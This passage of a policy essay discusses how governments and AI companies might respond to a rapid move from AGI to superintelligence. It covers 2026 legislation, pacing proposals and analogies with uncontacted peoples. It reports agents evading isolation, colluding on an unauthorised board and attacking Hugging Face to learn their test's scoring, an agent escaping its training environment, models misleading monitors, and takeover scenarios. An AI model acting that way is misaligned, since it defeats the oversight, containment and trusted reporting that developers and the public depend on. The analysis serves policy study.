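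China could close Wuhan so quickly because it needed no new law or agency, and because the harm was visible in hospitals. Other governments also had quarantine powers, but several were slow to use them. Britain announced its first national lockdown on 23 March, two months after Wuhan's. If infections double every three and a half days, roughly the British rate that month, a one-week delay quadruples them.

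The same pandemic produced one of the best examples of institutions speeding up. Moderna gave a volunteer its experimental vaccine about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genome, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine less than eleven months after the genome's publication. The fastest previous vaccine took about four years to develop.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. A NASA satellite had already recorded the low ozone levels, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol within 28 months of the report, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The first version only required members to halve CFC production, but it included regular reviews, and in 1990 the members agreed to end production altogether. This may be a good model for AI, because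 governments could agree on a weak rule early and tighten it as they learned more.

The US government built the atomic bomb quickly but was slow to regulate it. President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's warning about fission in October 1939, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later, though it started with only $6,000. After the army took charge in 1942, it produced a working bomb in less than three years. The public learned of the project when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect more than 24 years later.

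The European figure understates how long lawmaking took, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and legislators could add to an existing bill when ChatGPT appeared. The duties on general-purpose models took effect four years and three months after the proposal, and the power to fine companies for breaking them came a year later. The proposal barely dealt with such models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier.

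In all four cases, somebody acted before the authorities had established what they were facing. Most of these early actions were small or missed the main problem. Italy's block lasted about four weeks and was about privacy. Taiwan's airport checks were the exception because they began a serious response, and Taiwan recorded only seven COVID deaths in 2020. A government that waits for proof of AGI before acting would be requiring more certainty than governments had in any of these cases.

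Institutions would probably respond to AI after AGI more as they did to fission than as they did to COVID. A company could make years of progress on its own computers without producing any public sign as obvious as full hospitals, and few governments have a power over AI that is as ready to use as quarantine. Unlike in 1939, though, politicians are already paying attention.

### The warning from Hugging Face

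In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it should still be taken seriously, because a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could be catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and his company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, though he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

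The break-in is evidence that developers can lose control of agents. It is much weaker evidence about how near superintelligence is, since agents don't need to match top experts to attack a website. It was still an unusually useful warning because it happened in public and outsiders could investigate it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A state can sue quickly because it can use existing laws. But a court can take years to decide, and its ruling would mainly concern what OpenAI did in July 2026, several generations of models earlier.

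The White House moved sooner, with a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported on 30 September that President Trump and six AI firms had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If they comply, auditors will be in place about three months after the agreement, which is faster than any legislature is likely to act.

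An executive order issued with the accord renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). This may make actual superintelligence harder to recognise. If an agency uses the term for simple programs such as mail sorters, it will need a different term for a system that outperforms every human expert.

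The US government has also taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline is easier to agree on than a limit on weapons or AI because neither side has to give anything up.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that Britain use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. International rules could apply to developers that British law can't reach. But G20 leaders usually meet late in the year and their declarations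 aren't legally binding, so waiting for them could leave Britain without a treaty or an AI law at the end of 2027.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China has written AI rules quickly before. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and two years before the EU's rules for the underlying models. But China's rules mostly governed what chatbots could tell the public, and controlling how fast a company's AI improves is much harder.

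### Six months in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In the faster scenarios, less than three years pass between AGI and superintelligence. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

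The mood in Congress changed after the summer. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Three days later, Senator Adam Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators' draft included a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. By 16 September, however, the chance to pass anything before November's elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

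By early December Congress had three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **Main control** | Federal safety standards, which models must meet | A licence before release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards |
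| **Limits on how fast AI improves** | Yes | No | No |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from June. SAFE would also have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, which the disclosure laws now in force don't require. It would let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves and require human oversight of the research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

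Politicians' understanding of the problem therefore improved a great deal in six months, but none of their proposals is law yet. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January has to start again in the next one. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it by July 2027, which would be very fast, they would not apply until January 2029. That is well after an SAR would arrive if the forecasts of 2027 are right.

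The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. These could matter even in a one-year transition, but the Secretary would need to know when to use them. If the embedded evaluators are among the measures that take 18 months, the Secretary would have the power to stop a model long before having the best source of information about it.

### Agreed limits on capability

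Some developers have proposed deliberately lengthening the buffer period. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

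OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. People could use it without settling whether a model counts as AGI, and a company can measure it before turning the model into a product. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

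Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that perplexity is easy to game, takes no account of reinforcement learning and would push companies towards more of that training. This push could defeat the purpose of a limit, because a company could stop pretraining just short of it and use the spare chips to make the model more capable in ways perplexity doesn't measure.

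The limits would also be hard to set because the pace of progress has changed recently. OpenAI's perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, so a limit that would have been more than two years away at the old rate is now less than four months away.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are closer than a text-prediction score to what regulators need to know about self-improvement, but they involve more judgement, so they would depend heavily on the independent evaluators to whom Anthropic plans to give access.

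OpenAI's proposal has no number for the first limit, no inspector and no penalty. The company had left similar details open in 2023, when it called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems in *Governance of superintelligence* but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". It gave better evidence of good faith in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is also its argument for shared rules.

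Companies may need government help to agree on such rules. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

### A compulsory wait between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown but rejects a full stop. He wants a law that includes speed limits on self-improvement, and Anthropic has started with a voluntary one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

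In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous levels. The table shows how much time waits of different lengths would guarantee if each model had to help build the next and everything else happened instantly.

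| Wait after each model | Most rounds in a year | Least time for six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 months |

On these assumptions Häggström is right about the 14 days, but the longer waits would be a serious restriction. They would impose the minimum generation time that, in Ord's analysis, prevents runaway progress. A wait also matters more as research speeds up. Adding 14 days hardly changes the length of a nine-month round, but it doubles a two-week round.

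The loopholes are large, though. During the wait, people and older models can continue the research, so the next model might be nearly ready when the wait ends. A company could also make fewer, bigger improvements, or argue that a model doesn't advance the frontier.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were better security for the model and better alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have expected these measures to cost the company much.

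### The case for stopping

Häggström wants companies to stop training models, because nobody knows how close the dangerous level is and slower development could still reach it. A stop would also be simpler to define than a limit on the pace of development. Inspectors would only need to check whether a company was training a model, not measure how much more capable it had become.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, thinks AI can do great good, and believes companies can build it safely. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.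 This is a good argument for slowing down, but it supports a one- or two-year pause about equally well.

Scientists have tried voluntary restraint before, with mixed results. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. In July 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories largely complied, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety principles seven months later, and US government guidelines followed in June 1976, less than two years after the call for a halt. But no multibillion-dollar companies were waiting for the biologists' results, and the experiments could resume once laboratories had suitable containment, while nobody has an equally clear test for when it would be safe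 to resume training AI.

A pause that stopped training but let ideas and chips accumulate might only postpone the fast transition. When training resumed, capabilities could jump, as gw thinks they did after OpenAI's two stalled years of pretraining. The delay would still help if governments used it to prepare.

### What AI advice could speed up, and what can't wait for it

AI tools could help governments keep up with advances in AI. They can already summarise thousands of consultation responses, compare drafts of a law and search company reports for contradictions. Forethought recommends building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice before an intelligence explosion begins, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them.

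Much of the delay in government, however, comes from steps other than analysis. In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked, but the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee didn't meet to consider it for almost a month. By early December, more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID. Forethought suggests that one reason for the delay may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Software that could review the trial data in a minute would not have shortened that notice period.

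Legislatures have the same problem. If a law takes 18 months to pass, and drafting and analysis take up four of them, AI that did both instantly would still leave 14 months of consultation, bargaining and votes. Governments could shorten those stages too, but some of them exist so that people affected by a law can object to it. AI might help more by preparing several versions of a law in advance, so that a parliament could debate them before the law was needed.

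Officials would also need advice they can trust on whether to halt a model. The best advice might come from another of the company's models, or from the model itself, and some internal models have already misled the people monitoring them. If companies keep their best models in-house, governments will be using weaker systems to check stronger ones. Independent evaluators can reduce this problem if they are already in place when the decision comes.

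MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions can't be put off until a superintelligent adviser is available. Weapons that earlier AI helps to design, for example, could arrive first. Other decisions determine who gets the adviser and how soon, so delaying them means accepting whatever the leading company has chosen. Slow institutions also need reform before technological change speeds up, because the reform has to pass through them.

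Agreements to share power may be the most urgent, because companies and countries have more reason to promise fair treatment to whoever comes second while they still think they might come second themselves. Once one of them has a clear lead in automated research, it has much less to gain from signing.

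## The comparison with uncontacted communities

People can bargain over superintelligence only if they know that it exists or soon will. A comparison with the few communities that still live apart from the rest of the world gives one reason to think most people might not know.

An uncontacted community can live for generations near a far more capable society and see many traces of it. Planes pass overhead, and bottles and pieces of ships wash up on the beach. People there can describe these things as well as anyone, but explaining them takes ideas such as factories, air forces and states, which they have had no reason to form, so they have to rely on the ideas they already have. Most of humanity might be in the same position with superintelligence. People would see new medicines, odd movements in markets or a run of scientific discoveries, and attribute them to clever companies or a good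 year for research. A shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence would give them less chance to form better ideas.

### Three different claims

People use comparisons like this to make three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that humanity would fail to recognise superintelligence, that humanity would have no influence over it, and that it would leave humanity alone.

People can notice something as plain as a shortage of fish without recognizing its cause. Uncontacted islanders would be the first to notice a smaller catch, but if warmer seas were the cause, they could hardly trace it to power stations on another continent.

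The economics blogger Noah Smith is mainly concerned with influence in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026). He argues that humanity has mostly lost control of its destiny, and that even many people in the technology industry haven't grasped this. The essay opens with a line from Charlo, a Native American leader who spoke out against white settlement in 1876. According to *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, Smith compares someone who asks whether AI will take their job to a Sioux man in 1840 asking whether the settlers will take his buffalo. The settlers will take the buffalo, but they have come to build a new economy on the land where the buffalo live. Native Americans quickly learned to use guns and horses, but they could not match the settlers' whole system of writing, companies, shipbuilding and bureaucracy.

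This claim doesn't depend on ignorance, since the Sioux of 1840 had traded with white people for decades. Huxiu's retelling has Native Americans losing control of their future on the day Europeans landed, which is far too early. The Comanche dominated the southern plains into the nineteenth century, and the Lakota and their allies defeated the US cavalry at the Little Bighorn in the same year as Charlo's speech, almost four centuries after Columbus. The weaker side had a long time to fight, trade and make treaties, while a society with a year or two between AGI and superintelligence would have far less.

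A participant in one forum discussion used the Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, as an example of what successful AI alignment could look like. India gains almost nothing from them and could easily take the island, but it lets them live as they choose. One objection is that a child born there has no realistic chance to choose anything else. If a superintelligence treated humanity this way, people would keep their customs, but they would also continue to suffer from diseases that it could cure.

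### North Sentinel Island

The Sentinelese may number up to 400, according to Jeziorki's *We are all Sentinelese* (2023). India forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles of their island, and its navy patrols the area. The islanders have shot arrows at approaching boats and low-flying helicopters. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary.

The islanders have long known about outsiders. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to the colonial headquarters at Port Blair. All six fell ill, the couple died, and Portman sent the children home with presents. When a cargo ship ran aground on the reef in 1981, the islanders took iron from the wreck to make tools and weapons. In 1991 they accepted coconuts from the hands of visiting Indian officials, though India stopped such visits a few years later.

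No outsider speaks the language of the Sentinelese, so nobody knows how they explain ships and helicopters. Their behaviour does suggest that they regard strangers as dangerous. If so, they are right, because they probably have little immunity to common infections. They would then understand the fact about India that matters most to their survival without knowing what India is. This weakens the claim that people must understand a stronger power before they can respond sensibly to it. But the Sentinelese can keep outsiders away only because India allows it, as they could not stop its navy with arrows.

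Other peoples in the same archipelago fared worse. When the British founded a prison colony at Port Blair in 1858, several thousand Great Andamanese lived on the larger islands nearby. By 1961, disease and the loss of their land had reduced them to 19. The Sentinelese fared better in large part because they live on a remote island that nobody else badly wanted. Using them as the example of how the strong treat the weak leaves out the groups that were nearly wiped out.

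Humanity might be in a worse position than the islanders, because it lives on land and uses energy that a superintelligence could want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could keep humanity alive using a small fraction of its resources. The AI would have to care about humanity at least a little, just as people would probably care enough about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses not to let it die out. According to *But why would the AI kill us?*, however, getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. India's restraint doesn't show which view is right, because the officials who chose it were human and already shared many values with the islanders.

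A stronger power could also do harm without meaning to. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes a scenario in which aliens accidentally crush people while doing something unrelated. The paper notes that humans generally prefer not to wipe out other species but often put other things first.

### The New Guinea highlands in the 1930s

The best historical case of people not knowing about a more powerful society comes from New Guinea. In 1930, Australian gold prospectors led by Michael Leahy walked into the highlands, where outsiders had expected empty mountains, and found farming valleys that were home to perhaps a million people. Shells from the coast had reached the highlanders through chains of trade, but most did not know that white people existed.

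Fifty years later, for the documentary *First Contact*, Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed highlanders who remembered the prospectors' arrival. Many had taken the pale strangers for the spirits of dead relatives. This was a reasonable guess for people who knew everyone in the surrounding valleys and had only one explanation for a human figure from anywhere else. Some tested the guess by watching where the strangers relieved themselves and inspecting their excrement, and concluded that the strangers were human.

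So the highlanders corrected their first mistake by ordinary investigation. It took them much longer to find out what the men's arrival would mean. The prospectors shot people in several clashes. They paid for food and labour with shells, and flew in so many that the shells lost much of their value. Australian officials followed, banned clan warfare and took over the government of the region. There were dysentery epidemics in the 1940s. But many highlanders later did well as coffee growers, and some were in parliament when Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975, 42 years after the first planes landed near Mount Hagen.

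The highlanders worked out fairly quickly what the strangers were, but the consequences took decades to become clear. People might likewise recognise a superintelligence within weeks and still have no idea how it would change their work or government. If superintelligence followed AGI within a year or two, they would have to work out those effects before it arrived.

### Isolated groups in the Amazon

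In 2008 Brazil's agency for indigenous peoples, Funai, released photographs of men painted red aiming arrows at a plane. News reports suggested that the men could not know what the plane was, though nobody had asked them. *They are almost certain not to understand what the plane is* (2008), an online post that takes its title from this coverage, also repeats the guess that they saw it as a spirit or a large bird.

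*No Contact* (Malik, 2011) describes another group of about 200 people in Brazil's Javari region. Aerial photographs showed four large communal houses and fields of corn and bananas. Malik writes that glimpses of survey planes are the closest these people will come to learning about the outside world. That claim is probably too strong. Savage Minds' *A good article on 'uncontacted tribes'* quotes the journalist Rachel Nuwer, who reports that today's "uncontacted" peoples all have some history of contact, if only from seeing a plane, and that they usually stay away out of fear. Outsiders murdered and enslaved many isolated groups in past centuries, and in some places within living memory. *first contact again again* (2011) therefore calls them "voluntarily out of contact" instead.

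People who have come out of isolation give similar accounts. In 2014, members of a group from the border with Peru approached a village in the Brazilian state of Acre. They told interpreters who spoke a related language that outsiders had shot at their people and burned their houses. Several of them caught flu soon after making contact.

Disease has often been the worst result of contact. Brazilian officials contacted the Panará in 1973, while the government was building a road through their territory, and two years later 79 of several hundred were left. *The Last Uncontacted People* recounts that Brazil had a policy of making contact but reversed it in 1987 because contact invariably brought disease and conflict. Officials now watch isolated groups from the air and give them rights to their land.

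These histories show that many isolated groups know there are powerful strangers nearby and hide from them for that reason. This mostly contradicts the popular picture, in which people gaze at a plane with no idea that another society exists. These groups are better examples of people with little influence over a stronger society than of people who fail to recognise one.

### How the comparison maps onto AI

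| Feature | Isolated communities | The public and superintelligence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Outsiders can photograph a village whose people know little about them | A company and its AI could know far more about the public than the public knew about them | Good |
| **Control of contact** | Mostly with governments, though traders and missionaries break the rules | With the company, while it keeps its best model in-house | Good |
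| **Origin** | The outsiders come from elsewhere | People build AI and train it on human writing | Poor |
| **Daily experience** | Rare glimpses | Many people use weaker versions every day | Poor |
| **Information** | No press and often no shared language | Journalists, courts, researchers and talkative employees | Poor |
| **Withdrawal** | People can move deeper into the forest | Few people could avoid AI, but voters could restrict it | Mixed |
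| **Ability to learn** | Equal on both sides | Much greater on the AI's side | Poor |

The differences in origin, daily experience and information make the public look better informed than an isolated community, but the difference in ability to learn makes the public's position look worse. A highland child could grow up to fly a plane, because the gap between the two societies was in knowledge and equipment. Nobody knows whether people could similarly learn to follow what a superintelligence was doing.

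It also isn't obvious who would be on the stronger side. In the early months, it might be the AI company rather than the AI. Wertheim (2026), in *Who says ‘we’ white man?*, calls AI alignment a new colonialism and asks who counts as "we" when people talk about shared risks. The comparison fits a divided society better than humanity as a whole, because an engineer with access to the best internal model and a farmer who has never used a chatbot would not be in the same position.

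The strongest evidence against the comparison is that people inside the companies talk openly about their plans, whereas no isolated community has had such a source inside the other society. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warned of "an alien intellect exceeding our own" in *An Alien Mind*, published on the company's website, and called for international coordination. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that AI able to develop its own successor could exist within two years, and compared such a system to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head.

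### Why using AI every day might not help

People can notice advanced AI without understanding its significance, so most might still misjudge it despite open warnings and daily use. Pachocki recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague saw early results from reasoning models and were "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this", which he was still trying to do three years later. He adds that even developers are finding it harder to tell exactly how capable their systems are.

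People's familiarity with AI could make superintelligence harder to recognize. The highlanders could see straight away that the men with pale skin were something new. An office worker whose AI assistant became superintelligent overnight might notice only that its answers had improved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that AIs will be "wearing human costumes", because developers train them to seem human and they may have reasons to keep up the impression.

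People may also look for the wrong signs. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) calls it naive to search for aliens by listening for radio signals. Humans took only about a century to move from AM and FM radio to digital transmissions, which sound like noise to anyone without the key. *Contact Inequality* (2020) argues that a search for technology like our own may fail if the first civilisation we find is likely to be much older than ours. Tests for AGI based on whether a machine can do existing human jobs have a similar weakness, because a system could do something of great importance that is nobody's job.

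A society might also resist acknowledging superintelligence for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* suggests that a culture that acknowledged another's overwhelming superiority might see its own values and beliefs dissolve. If so, politicians, professors and priests would have reasons to put off admitting that a machine had surpassed them. The Point's *On Preservation* describes what might follow such an admission. It draws on the philosopher Jonathan Lear's study of Plenty Coups, a Crow chief who said of the years after the buffalo had gone that "nothing happened". The Crow knew who had taken over the plains, but they had lost the way of life that made a brave deed count as brave. The essay warns that AI could make our own guiding ideas meaningless in the same way. A society could therefore recognise superintelligence and still not know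 how to live with it.

Most people, however, don't have to recognise superintelligence by themselves. Very few people could have explained nuclear fission in 1945, but the public learned of the atomic bomb within hours because it had newspapers, which could ask physicists. One expert who understood an AI system and had the public's trust would put a modern society far ahead of the highlanders in 1930. This advantage would last only while some experts could still judge the system for themselves. If they all had to rely on the AI's explanations, they would be much closer to villagers asking a visitor what his plane was for.

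### Aliens, a second species and ants

Other comparisons assume a wider gap. In *Protecting Primitive Civilizations*, Cannon (2008) moved from the Brazilian photographs to asking whether humanity lives beside more advanced civilisations. Cotra applies the idea of alien contact to AI, writing that on the fastest view of takeoff we are a few years from "first contact with an unfathomably advanced alien species". The comparison conveys how strange superintelligence might be, but people usually imagine first contact as an unmistakable event, such as a ship appearing in the sky, while AI would more likely arrive as a product update.

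Carlsmith discusses a simpler version, the "second species" argument, which says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He likes it as a quick way to convey the worry but calls it "very far from airtight logic", and points out that we get to build AIs, unlike aliens. He also regrets that it presents them only as competitors, when meeting a new kind of mind could also call for curiosity and care. The argument is less useful than the highlands case for judging whether anyone would notice, because it assumes that both species already know about each other.

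Writers usually use ants to illustrate a gap in intelligence that no amount of teaching could close. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) says that people asking what a superintelligence would do are like ants asking, five million years ago, what humans might do to their anthills in 2025. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer develops the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through invented memoirs of humans who serve ants.

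In one memoir, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to kill more of them, and some ants get eaten. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards because they have no concept of a farm. In another, humans may only give the ants information. The humans tell the ants where food and predators are but fail to explain infectious disease, and the ants die of a fungus. In a third, humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, so many colonies collapse. Conitzer concludes that we might never know "what hit us", even if a superintelligence was trying to follow our wishes.

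The memoirs show a conflict between safety and usefulness. Every rule that limits the humans to actions the ants can understand also stops the humans from helping in the ways that would matter most. Conitzer admits that the analogy is flawed in several ways. Ants did not create humans, and both evolved, whereas humans create AI. He also suspects that many researchers who talk about aligning superintelligence are picturing something much closer to us than we are to ants.

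A further difference is that humans can't hold a conversation with ants, while AI systems already explain difficult mathematics to people in ordinary language. A superintelligence that wanted to be understood could presumably explain things better. Its explanations might leave a lot out, as a doctor's do with a small child, but the child can still learn that the medicine is for a cough. The memoirs are most worrying for choices where even a simplified account would mislead.

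### What an analogy can establish

A commenter on *That Alien Message*, a parable about superintelligence, contrasts two ways of thinking about a new situation. One is to build a model that still works when circumstances change. The other is to carry "a little bag of stories", pick the one most like the present and act as if it were happening again. Even among stories from the Andaman Islands, the choice changes the prediction. Someone who picked the Sentinelese would expect a superintelligence to leave humanity in peace, but picking the Great Andamanese would lead them to expect near extinction.

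Intelligent, observant highlanders took prospectors for ghosts, which shows that people don't always recognise a far more powerful society when they meet it. But this case is no basis for estimating how likely the public is to make a similar mistake about AI, or how long the mistake would last.

Analogies can also suggest what to check. The highlanders corrected their mistake about the strangers because they could follow them around and examine what they left behind. Outside evaluators can do something similar when they can test an unreleased model, but a public that has only the company's description of it cannot. The groups in the Amazon learned to keep their distance because of what earlier outsiders had done to them, and they had generations to pass that knowledge on.
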